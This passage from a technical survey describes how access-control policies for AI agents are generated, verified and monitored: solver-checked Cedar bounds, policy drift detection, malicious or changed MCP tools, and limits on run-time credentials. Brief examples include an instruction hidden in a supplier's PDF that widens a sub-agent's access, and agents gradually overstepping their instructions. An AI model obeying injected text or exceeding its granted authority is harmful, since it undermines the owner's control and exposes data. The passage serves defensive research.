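The model then maps each sentence to the requests it affects. "The producer may also download any track" could mean that the producer has separate access or that a band member must also be the producer. The map must record one reading, and here the word "also" favours separate access. The map also records whether the document lists every way to gain access. If that is unclear, AutoCedar sends the question to the reviewer.

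Next, the model writes a short Cedar condition for each sentence. Cedar's validator and solver discard conditions that cannot be right, such as one that allows every request or none, before the reviewer sees them. Ordinary code then combines the approved conditions into bounds:

```
band      =  member of this album's band  ∧  track not under embargo
producer  =  is a producer  ∧  track not under embargo

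lower bounds:   band   and   producer
upper bound:    band ∨ producer
```

The embargo appears in both lower bounds because it applies to every way of downloading. Since the document's list is complete, the policy must allow exactly the requests in these two bounds. If the list were open-ended, the embargo would be the only upper bound on what the policy allows.

Finally, a model writes the policy, and Cedar's solver compares it with the bounds. To illustrate a mistake, Vatsa and colleagues removed the embargo rule from a correct policy. The solver returned a request in which the producer downloads an embargoed track. AutoCedar passes such counterexamples back to the model with an instruction to tighten the policy, or to loosen it if it breaks a lower bound. The model has 20 attempts by default and cannot change the bounds.

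This last step, finding a policy that meets the bounds, is easier than getting the bounds right. Vatsa and colleagues acknowledge that joining the lower bounds gives a policy that passes any bounds AutoCedar calculates, so the model has to search only when the bounds come from elsewhere. CedarBench, their set of 221 tasks, supplies such bounds, and AutoCedar met them in every task at an average cost of less than five cents.

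### How often the verified policy is the right one

Vatsa and colleagues tested AutoCedar on 200 cases, each with an English requirement and a reference policy. They compared it with a direct method, in which the same model simply wrote the policy. Both methods received the requirement and the schema but not the reference. A solver then checked whether each resulting policy allowed exactly the same requests as the reference.

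A second test used existing requirements documents for course registration, conference management and medical records. This time both methods also had to generate the schema, and the researchers counted how many of 316 test requests the schema could express.

| | AutoCedar | Direct generation |
|---|---|---|
| Policies equivalent to the reference, of 200 | 178 | 132 |
| Requests the schema could express, of 316 | 270 | 253 |
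| Expressible requests decided correctly | 268 | 109 |

In the first test, AutoCedar finished 197 cases, each with a valid proof that the policy met its own bounds. However, 19 of the policies differed from the reference because the bounds were wrong. Of these, 17 granted too much access because a lower bound required them to allow requests that the reference denies.

The error rate could be higher in practice. A language model wrote the 200 requirements from exact specifications, so they are clearer than most real documents. The test also supplied the schema, which left little room for mistakes like the one about bands.

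In the second test, AutoCedar did better than direct generation on all three documents, but most of the difference came from the medical records. Direct generation decided only 51 of 189 expressible requests correctly there, compared with 58 of 64 across the other two documents.

These results do not cover human review, which Vatsa and colleagues have not yet evaluated. A model reviewer compares each statement with the document, so it can catch a condition that misstates its sentence. A person may also know things the document leaves out, such as that the app hosts more than one band. AutoCedar stops the run if a person still objects to the map of sentences after three rounds, but if a model still objects, a second model from a different family decides whether the objection stands.

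In a separate study, 14 people compared extracts from the two methods' policies and preferred AutoCedar's in 82 of 98 answers. This suggests AutoCedar's policies are easier to judge, but the study did not test whether people would notice a wrong bound.

### From an agent's instructions to Cedar

Agent developers already have much of the text needed for this translation. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) describes a pipeline from the company Sondera that starts from an agent's standing instructions, its MCP tool descriptions and any written policies. Code derives a schema from the tool descriptions, and a model drafts the Cedar rules. Cedar's tools reject drafts with errors, contradictions or rules that have no effect. Another model then judges whether the rules match the text.

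The pipeline has no separate bounds, so its formal checks find only general faults. It relies on the judging model to assess whether the rules match the instructions. According to Vatsa and colleagues, AgentCore's own tool for translating English into policies also checks only general properties.

Mondl and colleagues tested the pipeline on an 88-rule policy for an assistant that handles medical records. The policy comes from *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026). Hong and colleagues needed it for MedAgentBench, a benchmark without safety rules. They used GPT-5.2 and an automated hazard analysis to propose the rules, then judged 57 to be in scope and 34 to be enforceable by ordinary code. They wrote checks for 23 of the 34 by hand. Ten of the other 11 needed medical knowledge, such as the right dosage units for each drug, and the benchmark already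 enforced the remaining one.

The Sondera pipeline covered more of the 88 rules without hand-coding. Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the agent against the new Cedar rules and some that a model had copied from the code of Hong and colleagues. Depending on the agent's tools, the rules blocked 94% to 100% of the ordinary-task runs in which the agent tried to write to a patient's record.

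Mondl and colleagues attribute the high rate to the policy's wider coverage. However, a policy that prevented the agent from doing its job would produce the same figures, and the study did not measure whether the agent could still complete its tasks. The two rules that fired most often, 416 times each, require the agent to repeat the patient's details and obtain the user's confirmation before a write. A live agent could respond to a denial by asking for confirmation and trying again, but this is impossible in a recorded run.

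Hong and colleagues tested an agent on ordinary tasks with and without their 23 checks. Without the checks, the agent broke at least one of the corresponding rules in 23% of tasks. With them, it broke none, and the share of tasks it completed rose from 59% to 67%. They suggest that a clear error message helps the agent find a permitted way to finish. The improvement is less certain than these figures imply, because the agent completed 64% of tasks with a simpler set of tools and no checks, and the difference between 64% and 67% could be due to chance.

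The published Sondera rules also reverse default denial: one rule permits everything, and forbid rules then take access away. The rule about repeating the patient's details applies only if the request includes session data. Without that data, the write goes ahead unless another rule forbids it. The rules are valid Cedar, so they pass a syntax check. A solver would find the gap if the owner supplied an upper bound that requires confirmation for every write.

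Some instructions are too vague to translate into policies. Hong and colleagues reviewed 80 benchmarks for agent safety and security and found that 68 stated no rules precise enough to verify. One told the agent not to fulfil "anything unsafe". Code could not enforce even some of the precise rules, such as keeping a neutral tone or never inventing information.

### Training models with counterexamples

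Zhou and colleagues tested how well two large models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, wrote policies at the first attempt from 375 requirements. At least 97% of each model's policies were valid Cedar, but only 33.6% of GPT-6 Astra's and 30.7% of Claude Opus 5's passed every check. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) points to a similar problem in Rego, another policy language. After an evaluation on 372 written access rules, it concludes that the main difficulty is interpreting and validating the English, not writing the code.

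RAISE trains smaller models in two stages. In the first, a model learns to imitate policies that have passed verification. In the second stage, the model writes eight policies for each new requirement. If all eight fail, a pass-or-fail score gives it nothing to learn from, so RAISE shows it descriptions of the failed checks, with counterexamples where the solver has found them, and lets it try again. RAISE then trains the model to produce the successful policies without these hints.

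| Model | After imitation | After training with counterexamples |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 42.9% | 46.9% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 46.4% | 48.0% |

Both trained models did better than the two large ones, but more than half of their policies still failed. The gains from the second stage are small and come from a single training run. Counterexamples helped more when the model could use them to repair a policy. After the imitation stage, repair with counterexamples raised the 9B model's success rate from 42.9% to 64.0%, while telling it only that its policy had failed added two percentage points.

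Training worked much better within one organisation. Zhou and colleagues created an imaginary company with a fixed schema and six actions, such as reading and approving documents. Training on 1,024 examples of the company's rules raised the share of 256 test cases that the 9B model solved from 7.8% to 94.9%, even though every test case combined the rules in a new way. A real company might benefit similarly, since its vocabulary usually changes more slowly than its rules.

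AutoCedar produced the bounds for both the training and the main test, and people and language models checked only a sample of them against the English requirements. Zhou and colleagues warn that the trained models may have partly learned AutoCedar's reading of ambiguous requirements, which would give them an advantage over the large models. On CedarBench, whose bounds were not made for this training, the 9B and 27B models reached 43.4% and 52.5%, so much of what they learned seems to carry over.

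### Explaining a policy to its owner

Translating a finished policy back into readable terms gives its owner another chance to spot a mistake. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) first tested whether language models can do this reliably alone. The models described 587 AWS policies fluently. But when they had to predict the outcomes of 20 requests per policy, half of which were allowed, even the reasoning models were right only 59% to 68% of the time. Guessing would score 50%. Newer models may do better than those tested, which included Grok 3.

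Their tool, PolicySummarizer, uses exact methods to work out what a policy means and a language model only to make the result readable. It turns the policy into an automaton, a simple machine that accepts exactly the resource names the policy allows. From this it derives an exact regular expression, which in one example had more than 4,000 characters. A language model shortened it to:

```
(mp3s/A1/.*mp3)|(lyrics/A1/.*txt)
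```

The tool then compares the two expressions by counting names up to a fixed length:

*similarity = names matched by both / names matched by at least one*

If the score is below the user's threshold, the tool shows the exact expression instead. The average score on 746 policies from three cloud providers was 0.93.

The score, like other counts of requests, does not measure harm, so a summary of the invoice agent's role could leave out the bank loan and still score almost 1. Vatsa and colleagues recommend requiring a score of exactly 1 when the stakes are high.

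In a study, 41 people were asked to list all the storage that an overly broad policy exposed. With the raw policy, 61% answered correctly, compared with 100% with the summary. They were also asked which paths a new version of a policy had removed. The correct answer was none, which 39% gave with the raw text and 93% with the summary. Everyone used the raw text first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. A solver could have answered the second question by proving the two versions equivalent, but it would not have listed the storage that the broad policy exposed.

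### Whether a model can write its own limits

If a language model writes both a policy and its bounds, the two may provably agree only because the model made the same mistake in both. The 19 wrong policies from AutoCedar show that this happens. In their work on PolicySummarizer, Vatsa and colleagues describe a related paradox. If a specification is complete and unambiguous, ordinary software can compile it into a policy without a language model, but if it is ambiguous, there is no standard for checking the model's interpretation.

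Drafting and approving a policy can be separate steps. A model can find the ambiguous sentences and propose readings, and a person can choose between them. The solver then checks the policy regardless of who wrote it. The invoice agent's owner can also approve the bounds before the agent opens any supplier's PDF, so injected text cannot influence the bounds. This answers the objection if the reviewer judges independently, which is harder to ensure when the reviewer is another language model.

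In *claimcheck*, Amster, Baker and colleagues (2026) tested a way to make model review more independent. In their example, the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in increasing order, so a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. A model that has just read the requirement "sort a list" may expect the specification to describe sorting and overlook the gap. In claimcheck, one model therefore translates the specification into English without seeing the original requirement, and a second model compares the translation with the requirement.

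On 3,234 pairs of requirements and specifications in four formal languages, the method was 8.2 to 9.8 percentage points more accurate than a single model that saw both. Accuracy is the average of the share of faithful specifications judged correctly and the share of faulty ones judged correctly. Hiding the requirement from the translating model helped, since the method caught a share of faulty specifications 6.0 to 8.8 points lower when that model could see the requirement.

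Most of the improvement, however, came from fewer false alarms. In Lean, claimcheck caught 88.4% of faulty statements, fewer than the 95.9% caught by a single model given a list of harmless rewrites and common errors. When claimcheck also showed the judge the specification, the strongest judge barely improved on that simpler method. The tests did not include Cedar, and they used short specifications, which are easier to review than a long policy.

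Translating the formula back into English also checks it only against the written rule, not against what the owner intended. The condition `principal.role == "band member"` is translated back as "band members may download any track", which matches the original rule word for word, so a reviewer who sees only these two sentences would have no reason to object.

A concrete request could show the musician the difference. Amster and colleagues mention ARTEMIS, a tool for rules about the order of events, which shows users example sequences that distinguish one reading of a rule from another. For the album, a solver could look for a request that one condition allows and the other denies, provided the schema can express both. It would return a request from a member of another band to download a track, and the musician could decide whether to allow it without reading any Cedar.

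## Detecting policy drift

A policy that gives an agent the right access today may not do so next month. *Policy drift* is a change over time in what a principal can do, relative to the *baseline*, which is the access somebody approved.

Policy drift is a change in which requests succeed. Merging two allow rules into one is not drift if the same requests still succeed. Drift can also happen without a policy edit, when an agent gains access while its policy stays the same. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar term for a different problem, in which an agent oversteps its instructions through a series of steps that each seem reasonable. This can happen whether or not the agent's permissions have changed.

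### Four sources of drift

An agent's access can move away from its baseline in four ways:

- *Edited policy*: somebody changes the rules.
- *New resource or action*: the rules stay the same, but a wildcard in them covers something that did not exist before.
- *Changed tool*: a tool starts to behave differently under the same name.
- *Changed job*: the agent keeps access that its work no longer requires.

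Edits to an access policy can create a risk together even if each one is sensible. *How to Manage Privilege Drift in Multi-Agent Systems* (Wagner, 2026) describes a fictional agent that writes quarterly audit reports. At launch, it can read the year's financial data, read cloud costs and write a summary. Over the next three months, its developers let it read salaries, then use a tax-filing service, then send email. The agent now has six permissions instead of three and can email salary data to anyone.

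An agent's access can grow without anyone editing its role. The invoice agent's original role excludes only `finance/payroll/`, so if a colleague creates `finance/mergers/` for plans to buy a competitor, the agent can read them immediately. Similarly, a role that allows every action beginning with `Get` will also allow any such action that the cloud provider adds later.

The invoice agent's job could also shrink. If outside accountants take over the quarterly comparison with last year's invoices, the agent no longer needs those files. Its permissions haven't changed, but the baseline is out of date.

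### Comparing versions by meaning

A solver can find the effect of an edit by comparing the formulas for the old and new versions of a policy:

```
gained access  =  new ∧ ¬old
lost access    =  old ∧ ¬new
```

Running the permissiveness check in both directions, with the old version as the baseline, detects gained and lost access. Suppose a colleague edits the invoice agent's corrected role, replacing `finance/invoices/*` with `finance/invoices/2026/*` and `finance/receipts/*`. The solver might return `finance/receipts/0012.pdf` as an example of gained access and `finance/invoices/2025/0931.pdf` as an example of lost access.

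*Verification and Change-Impact Analysis of Access-Control Policies* (Fisler, Krishnamurthi and colleagues, 2005) calls this kind of comparison *change-impact analysis*. Its example is a company that finds sensitive information on its public website. An administrator quickly edits the policy and the information disappears, but nobody knows what else the edit changed. The paper's tool, Margrave, lists the differences between the old and new policies without needing a formal statement of what the policy should do.

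The main example is a university's policy on grades, which lets professors view and assign internal and external grades. An author then adds teaching assistants to the policy and mistakenly gives them the same rights as professors. Margrave lists eight kinds of request that the new policy grants and the old one did not, one for each combination of action (view or assign), grade type (internal or external), and whether the assistant also has the student role. Four of them involve external grades, which assistants should not be able to view or assign. After the author corrects the rule, the comparison lists only requests for internal grades.

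Margrave represents a policy as a decision diagram, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions such as "Is the requester a student?" that ends in a decision. To compare two policies, it combines their diagrams into one that shows both decisions at each endpoint, such as "denied before, permitted now". A user can then check a property of the change itself, for example that it did not affect external grades. The comparison took two milliseconds on the policy of a working conference-management program with 50 yes-or-no variables.

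The manual for a later version, Racket's *The Margrave Tool for Policy Analysis*, shows a query that joins the formulas for gained and lost access with "or". In its example, two versions of a conference policy differ on whether a reviewer may read a paper they have been assigned but have a conflict of interest with. Somebody reading the two versions side by side could easily overlook that combination.

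### Checks before an edit takes effect

Before a new version of a policy goes live, IAM Access Analyzer's `CheckNoNewAccess` checks whether it grants any access that the old version didn't. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* gives the example of a policy that lets people start and stop only the cloud machines labelled with their own user name. A new version lists the same two actions but omits the condition about labels. A script that compared lists of actions would find no difference, but `CheckNoNewAccess` fails the new version because people could now stop one another's machines.

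AWS also shows how to run the check automatically whenever a developer proposes a change to a policy. If the check fails, the system posts the result beside the proposal, and the team can decide whether to accept the change. AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer introduces custom policy checks powered by automated reasoning* (2023) suggests that security teams automatically approve policies that pass and closely review only those that fail.

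AWS's *Checks for validating policies* describes several limits of the check. In the rare cases where the service cannot reach an answer, the check fails. If several rules cause a failure, it reports only one at a time, so a developer may have to fix the policy and rerun the check several times. It also analyzes only the policies it receives, so a check of the invoice agent's role would miss any access granted by the file store's own policy.

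`CheckNoNewAccess` looks for added access, but running it with the two versions swapped would find lost access. Losses matter most for organisation-wide policies, because one edit can stop many applications at once. These policies grant nothing themselves, but loosening one can still add access. For example, if an organisation-wide rule is all that prevents an overly broad role from reading payroll, removing that rule gives the role access to payroll even though nobody has edited the role.

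Amazon therefore checks proposed changes to its own organisation-wide policies against an upper and a lower bound on effective permissions. According to Barnett and colleagues, an internal tool sends the proposed policies to IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer together with the identity-based policies of the principals they affect. It checks that the change adds no access that Amazon always forbids and removes no permission that an application needs. The analyser handles about two million requests a week for all its users, but Barnett and colleagues don't report how often this check has stopped a change.

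### Alerts after an edit

People can also bypass the checks on proposed changes by editing a policy directly in a live account. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP04 Regular permission audits and access reviews* recommends rules in AWS Config, a service that monitors the settings of cloud resources. The rules detect changes to an agent's policies, role or permissions boundary in near real time and notify the security team. Without them, the team might not discover an unauthorised edit until its next scheduled review, weeks or months later.

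*KYA* (2026) applies a similar idea to an agent's configuration. It computes a *hash*, a short fingerprint of the text, from 18 settings that include the agent's instructions, tools and model. If the hash changes, KYA records the difference and flags it for human review. This can reveal a new sentence in the agent's instructions, which comparing access policies would miss. However, the hash also changes after a harmless rewording, and KYA is not designed to detect changes in how the tools themselves behave.

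The checks catch different sources of drift:

| Check | Edited policy | New resource or action | Changed tool | Changed job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `CheckNoNewAccess` against the previous version | gained access only | no | no | no |
| Amazon's check of organisation-wide policies | edits to those policies | no | no | no |
| AWS Config rules that run on a change | yes, after the edit | no | no | no |
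| Comparison with an upper bound | if the edit exceeds the bound | in advance, if the wildcard exceeds the bound | no | only after somebody updates the bound |
| Unused-access findings | no | no | no | partly |

Comparing policy versions cannot reveal the problem with `finance/mergers/`, because the policy did not change. Checking the role against the owner's upper bound would have revealed it before the folder existed, because the formulas cover every possible file name. If the owner has no upper bound, whoever creates a sensitive folder could run `CheckAccessNotGranted` on each agent's role with that folder as the forbidden resource.

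Unused-access findings only partly help when an agent's job changes. If the agent no longer needs last year's invoices, findings based on actions would not show that access as unused, because the agent still uses the same action to read new invoices.

### Tools that change behind the same name

None of these checks would have caught `postmark-mcp`, a package that agents could use to send email. According to Postmark, an email company, someone published the package under its name without permission and built trust over 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 then secretly copied every email to an outside server. The Hacker News' *first malicious mcp server found* (2025) reports that the change took one line of code and that people had downloaded the package 1,643 times.

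The invoice agent's Cedar policy would not stop this attack. It forbids the `cc` field and limits recipients, but the gateway checks the call before the tool runs. The agent could send Acme a message that the policy allows, and the mail tool would add the hidden copy afterwards. The policy, the call and the gateway's decision would all be the same as before the update.

Tools on MCP servers change often. Kraishan (2026), in *Same Name, Different Server*, examined the 8,900 servers in the public MCP registry that had published more than one version. Of these, 51.1% had changed their description, software packages or network address. In 40.6%, at least one change left every identifier the same. Most of these servers had rewritten their descriptions, but 370 had moved to a different host under the same registered name. Kraishan believes most of the moves were routine, but neither the registry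 nor the user's software can distinguish a routine move from a takeover.

Bharti (2026), in *Registry Descriptions Go Stale Unevenly*, found slower change than Kraishan did. Only 11.9% of registry entries changed within 30 days, and 3.3% changed their description. The results are compatible because Kraishan counted only servers with several versions and covered up to 11 months. Both studies probably miss many important changes, since the registry does not record the definitions of a server's tools. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) compared the tools themselves and found that later versions had modified 32.5% of the original tools and deprecated another 22.1%.

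Users can guard against some changes by pinning a package to an exact version, but its behaviour can still change. *ProbeID* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly sent the same inputs to 59 tools on 16 real servers over eleven weeks. Seven tools began to respond differently although their version numbers had not changed. If a server runs on somebody else's machine, its operator can also replace the code at any time.

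Chen and colleagues' system, ProbeID, records a trusted tool's responses to a set of test inputs. Before an agent uses the tool again, ProbeID sends a secret random selection of those inputs and compares the responses. In an experiment with substituted tools, corrupted data reached 9 of 16 tasks with ProbeID, compared with 15 of 16 without it. Some of the substitutes differed from the originals only on inputs that were not in the test set. ProbeID also cannot detect effects that never appear in a response, such as a mail tool sending a hidden copy and then replying "sent" as usual.

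### When permissions run out

All the policy comparisons so far assume that an agent can use a permission any number of times, but some policies set a limit, such as one refund per customer. *Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) shows that widening a limited permission can stop a legitimate task from working.

In their example, an agent may delete two objects, A and B, once each. Its policy lists two permissions, and each can be used once:

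```
original:   1. delete B          2. delete A
widened:    1. delete A or B     2. delete A
```

For each call, the system uses up the first permission on the list that matches and is still available. Under the original policy, the agent can delete A with permission 2 and then B with permission 1. Under the widened policy, deleting A uses up permission 1. Permission 2 does not cover B, so the agent can no longer delete B, but it can delete A a second time.

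| Calls, in order | Original policy | Widened policy |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | both succeed | B fails |
| B, then A | both succeed | both succeed |
| A, then A | second call fails | both succeed |

The widened policy has broken a legitimate task and allowed a forbidden one. Comparing the policies one request at a time would reveal neither problem. Both versions allow the agent to delete A and to delete B, so the formulas for gained and lost access have no solutions. A test run would also succeed if it happened to delete B first.

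No method of choosing which permission to use up always works, because the system has to choose before it knows which call will come next. Suppose one permission allows deleting A or B, another allows deleting A or C, and the first call deletes A. If the system uses the first permission, a later deletion of B will fail. If it uses the second, a later deletion of C will fail. Shivakumar and colleagues credit this argument to Barth and Mitchell, who in 2006 found the same problem in licences for digital media.

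Agenra therefore compares whole sequences of calls. A revision *preserves* the agent's workflows if every sequence that the old policy allowed is still allowed:

*sequences(old) ⊆ sequences(new)*

There may be too many sequences of calls to test one by one, so Agenra compares the counters that record how often the agent has used each permission. It tries to pair the old policy's counters with the new policy's so that whenever the old policy allows a call, the new one does too, and the updated counters are still paired. If the pairing includes the starting state, then by induction the new policy allows every sequence that the old one allows, whatever its length. Such a pairing always exists for some edits, such as raising a limit or adding a permission at the end of the list. For other edits, a program proposes a pairing and Lean verifies it.

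Shivakumar and colleagues tested this on 51 revisions. A separate program explored the possible sequences and found that 21 revisions preserved every workflow and 30 did not. Agenra certified all 21 and none of the 30. This is good evidence that the method works, but the researchers wrote the revisions themselves, so the test does not show how many real edits Agenra could certify. Agenra did certify one real edit, in which the app builder Dyad raised its free-message limit from five to ten. The proofs assume that calls run one at a time and that outside services give the same results under both policies.

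A revision can preserve every workflow and still be unsafe. If the owner of the original policy adds a second permission to delete A at the end of the list, every old sequence still works, but the agent can now delete A twice. Shivakumar and colleagues found the same problem in a program that sends the public part of a report to Alice once. Raising the limit on address lookups harmlessly lets the agent recheck Alice's address. Raising the limit on messages also preserves every workflow, but it permits a second message if a reviewer approves it. An owner therefore needs a separate check for forbidden sequences, just as a policy on single requests needs both an upper and a lower bound.

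### Baselines that are wrong

Comparing a policy with its previous version doesn't catch mistakes that were already in the previous version. For example, the invoice agent's original role passes when compared with itself because it grants no new access, even though it still lets the agent read the bank loan.

Drift can also get through a new-access check when each approved policy becomes the next baseline. In Wagner's example, the check would flag new access in each of the three months, but each time a reviewer would see one reasonable request and approve it. A comparison with the launch policy would show all three additions together, including the combination of salary data and email. Owners can keep the launch policy and run both comparisons. An upper bound on access based on the agent's job is better still, because it does not depend on the policy's history.

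A baseline may also be too strict. *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* (2026) generated requests that a company's employees might make to AI agents, and gave each department a ceiling on its permissions. In 46 cases, a request needed a permission above its department's ceiling. After a review, the researchers raised three ceilings and clarified the company's policy in two places. One clarification was that agents should read customer records from a central data warehouse, not the sales system. When the researchers generated the requests again, only three exceeded a ceiling.

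This 93% reduction does not by itself show that the policy improved, because raising a ceiling removes violations whether or not the extra access is justified. A company that raises its baseline whenever a check fails will soon have few alerts despite a great deal of drift. Each increase needs a reason based on the department's work.

### Too many alerts

If every edit to a policy's text raises an alert, reviewers will see many harmless alerts and may stop reading them carefully. Semantic comparison reduces the number of alerts because an edit that doesn't change which requests the policy allows won't raise one.

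Changes to tools are harder to filter. Bharti counted 38.7 changed descriptions a day across the whole MCP registry, or about two per thousand servers. A company that uses 50 servers could manage this, with about one change to review every ten days, but an organisation that screens the whole registry would have dozens to review each day.

Rechecking only the servers that have changed most often might save such an organisation time, but it would miss many changes. Bharti found that rechecking the top 5% would catch only about 20% of the known servers whose descriptions change next. Most servers that change have never changed before, and a ranking based on history also leaves out new servers. Bharti instead recommends rechecking a description whenever its hash changes and regularly reviewing the full registry.

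In Kraishan's results, servers that had changed without changing their identifiers had about three times the odds of a serious security finding. The findings came from an automated scanner, and only 56% of those in a hand-checked sample were real. Reviewers could also use this link to decide which servers to examine first, though it does not show that the changes caused the weaknesses.

AWS's guidance for agents warns that automated analysis alone produces findings nobody acts on, and that human reviews alone happen too rarely. It recommends using both and reviewing high-risk agents more often. People are especially important for noticing when an agent's job has changed, because the change may not appear in any policy or log. When the accountants take over the quarterly comparison, somebody who knows about the change has to remove the invoice agent's access to last year's files. If that access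 had an expiry date, it would end unless somebody renewed it.

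## Credentials issued at run time and the limits of static analysis

The credentials of a cloud role expire, and each time some component has to issue new ones, which may have different limits. Part of an agent's authority therefore depends on decisions made after its owner has checked the policies.

### How agents obtain authority while they run

On AWS, a program takes on a role by calling `AssumeRole`, which opens a temporary *session*. The caller can attach a *session policy*, a set of rules for that session alone. According to AWS, the session's permissions are the intersection of the role's own policy and the session policy. In an example from AWS, a role can read, write and delete the files in a storage bucket. A session policy that allows only reading and writing prevents deletion during that session, without requiring a second role.

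AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* recommends session policies for all credentials issued to agents, with sessions of 15 to 60 minutes. The role sets the broad limits and the session policy narrows them for one task. If an agent briefly needs more access, a separate program can grant it and withdraw it when the operation ends.

Services outside the cloud account often issue OAuth tokens instead. A token carries *scopes*, which are labels for groups of permissions. A service that receives a token may need to call a second service, and OAuth *token exchange* lets it trade the token for one that the second service accepts. The new token may name only the user, which is called *impersonation*, or both the user and the agent acting for the user, which is called *delegation*. If Marta, the clerk in the northern office, asks the invoice agent to open a file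 and the agent's token names only Marta, the file store's log will show that Marta opened it.

Agents can also start other agents and pass work to them. Suppose the invoice agent starts a sub-agent to read last year's invoices for the quarterly comparison:

```
owner  →  invoice agent  →  sub-agent  →  file store
```

At each step in the chain, the system must decide whether this party may take this action for this user. Cerbos, a company that sells authorization software, observes that most agents in these chains have permanent permissions of their own, so each can do far more than the request requires.

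### Standards and official guidance in 2026

Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) say in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* that the Model Context Protocol authorizes agents mainly through OAuth and follows the draft of OAuth 2.1. They wrote this draft paper for the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency that plans to demonstrate how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. Among other things, they asked the public how to establish least privilege for an agent when "its required actions might not be fully predictable when deployed".

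The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the notice for a November talk. The notice still describes the demonstration as planned. NIST's *Back to the Future* advises companies to give each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens instead of a user's password or a permanent key. NIST finalised guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse in September (NIST, 2026) and published *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* in October (Booth, 2026).

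Delegation along a chain of agents is the least settled part of issuing credentials at run time. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) finds that OAuth handles a single delegation well but not several in a row. Proposals to fill this gap have gone to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical standards. One of them, *Attenuating Agent Tokens* (2026), describes tokens that list the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. A holder can derive a narrower token from its own but never a wider one. According to the draft, no existing OAuth standard is known to enforce this rule along a chain and also let a service verify the whole chain offline.

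Cerbos' *Multi-hop delegation for AI agents, and how the consent chain gets lost* describes another draft, Transaction Tokens, which builds on token exchange. The main pieces are:

| Document | What it adds | Status |
|---|---|---|
| OAuth 2.0 | lets a user authorize an application | in wide use |
| Rich Authorization Requests | replaces broad scopes with detailed permissions | published OAuth extension |
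| Transaction Tokens | carries the user's identity and authorization through a chain of services | IETF draft |
| Attenuating Agent Tokens | lets each holder narrow a token but not widen it | IETF draft, March 2026 |
| AIMS | combines existing standards into a design for agent identity | individual draft, with unfinished security sections in April 2026 |

Many companies have not adopted even the older standards. Otsuka and colleagues cite industry figures showing that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared keys. A service cannot tell apart two agents that present the same key, so no policy can give them different permissions.

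### The argument from run-time issuance

Run-time credentials give rise to an objection to all the proofs an owner makes in advance:

1. A solver's proof covers every request, but only under a fixed set of policies.
2. Issuing a credential at run time changes which policies apply to an agent's requests.
3. Agents obtain credentials after the proof is complete.
4. The proof may therefore concern a system that no longer exists when the agent acts.

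The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but a limit proved for the role's policy still holds when a session policy is added. The session policy changes which policies apply, but it can only remove permissions that the role's policy grants. If the role's policy doesn't allow the invoice agent to read payroll, adding a session policy cannot allow it. A credential for a different role, such as `document-reader`, may allow requests that the first role did not, so the limit may not hold.

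Whether a proof survives depends on what it was about and on the direction of the change:

| Change while the agent runs | "The agent never exceeds its upper bound" | "The agent can always do its job" |
|---|---|---|
| A session policy narrows its access | still true | may become false |
| An extra credential widens its access | may become false | still true |

The objection therefore applies to an upper bound only if someone can issue a credential that adds authority. An owner can respond by proving a limit on the authority that credentials can grant, checking each credential as it is issued, or ensuring that each delegation can only narrow authority.

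### Proving a limit on everything that can be issued

Call the component that issues an agent's credentials the *issuer*. The invoice agent's owner cannot list all future session policies, because the agent's software will write them as the work requires. However, the proof doesn't need the list. Let *R* be the role's corrected policy, *S* any session policy and *U* the owner's upper bound. A request that exceeds the bound would have to satisfy:

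```
R ∧ S ∧ ¬U
```

The owner has already proved that no request satisfies *R ∧ ¬U*. Adding a session policy *S* only adds a constraint, so no request can satisfy *R ∧ S ∧ ¬U* either. The proof therefore covers every possible session policy, including those an attacker influences.

Suppose the invoice agent requests a session under its own role for the sub-agent. Depending on the session policy it attaches, the sub-agent gets:

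| Session policy allows reading | Sub-agent can read |
|---|---|
| `finance/invoices/2025/*` | last year's invoices |
| `finance/*` | all invoices |
| `finance/contracts/*` | nothing |

An instruction hidden in a supplier's PDF might produce the second row. That row gives the sub-agent more access than it needs, but no access to payroll or the bank loan.

The proof has to cover every role the issuer can use. Suppose some of last year's invoices are scans, and a developer lets the issuer open sessions under `document-reader` as well. Leaving out the principal, as in the check for a deputy gap, the owner now has to rule out any request that satisfies:

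```
(R ∨ D) ∧ ¬U
```

Here *D* is the policy of `document-reader`. The solver returns a request to read `finance/payroll/march.csv`. A well-written session policy would exclude that file, but the agent does not have to attach one. As with `scan-to-text`, the remedy is a separate role limited to `finance/invoices/`. The check must also include roles that the issuer can reach only through a chain of other roles.

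If the issuer can create roles, some of them do not exist yet when the owner runs the proof. AWS recommends a permissions boundary on every agent role, which caps the role's permissions even if somebody changes its policy. If the issuer can create roles only with a certain boundary attached, the owner can compare that boundary with *U* once, instead of checking each new role.

Under AWS's rules for evaluating requests, an allow rule in a resource's policy is enough to give some types of principal access, even if the boundary or session policy does not allow the request, so the boundary is not always the ceiling AWS describes. Such a rule in the file store's policy could let the sub-agent read the bank loan. The owner can include the file store's policy in the proof, or add a rule to the boundary that denies every read outside `finance/invoices/`, since a deny rule overrides an allow rule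 in any other policy.

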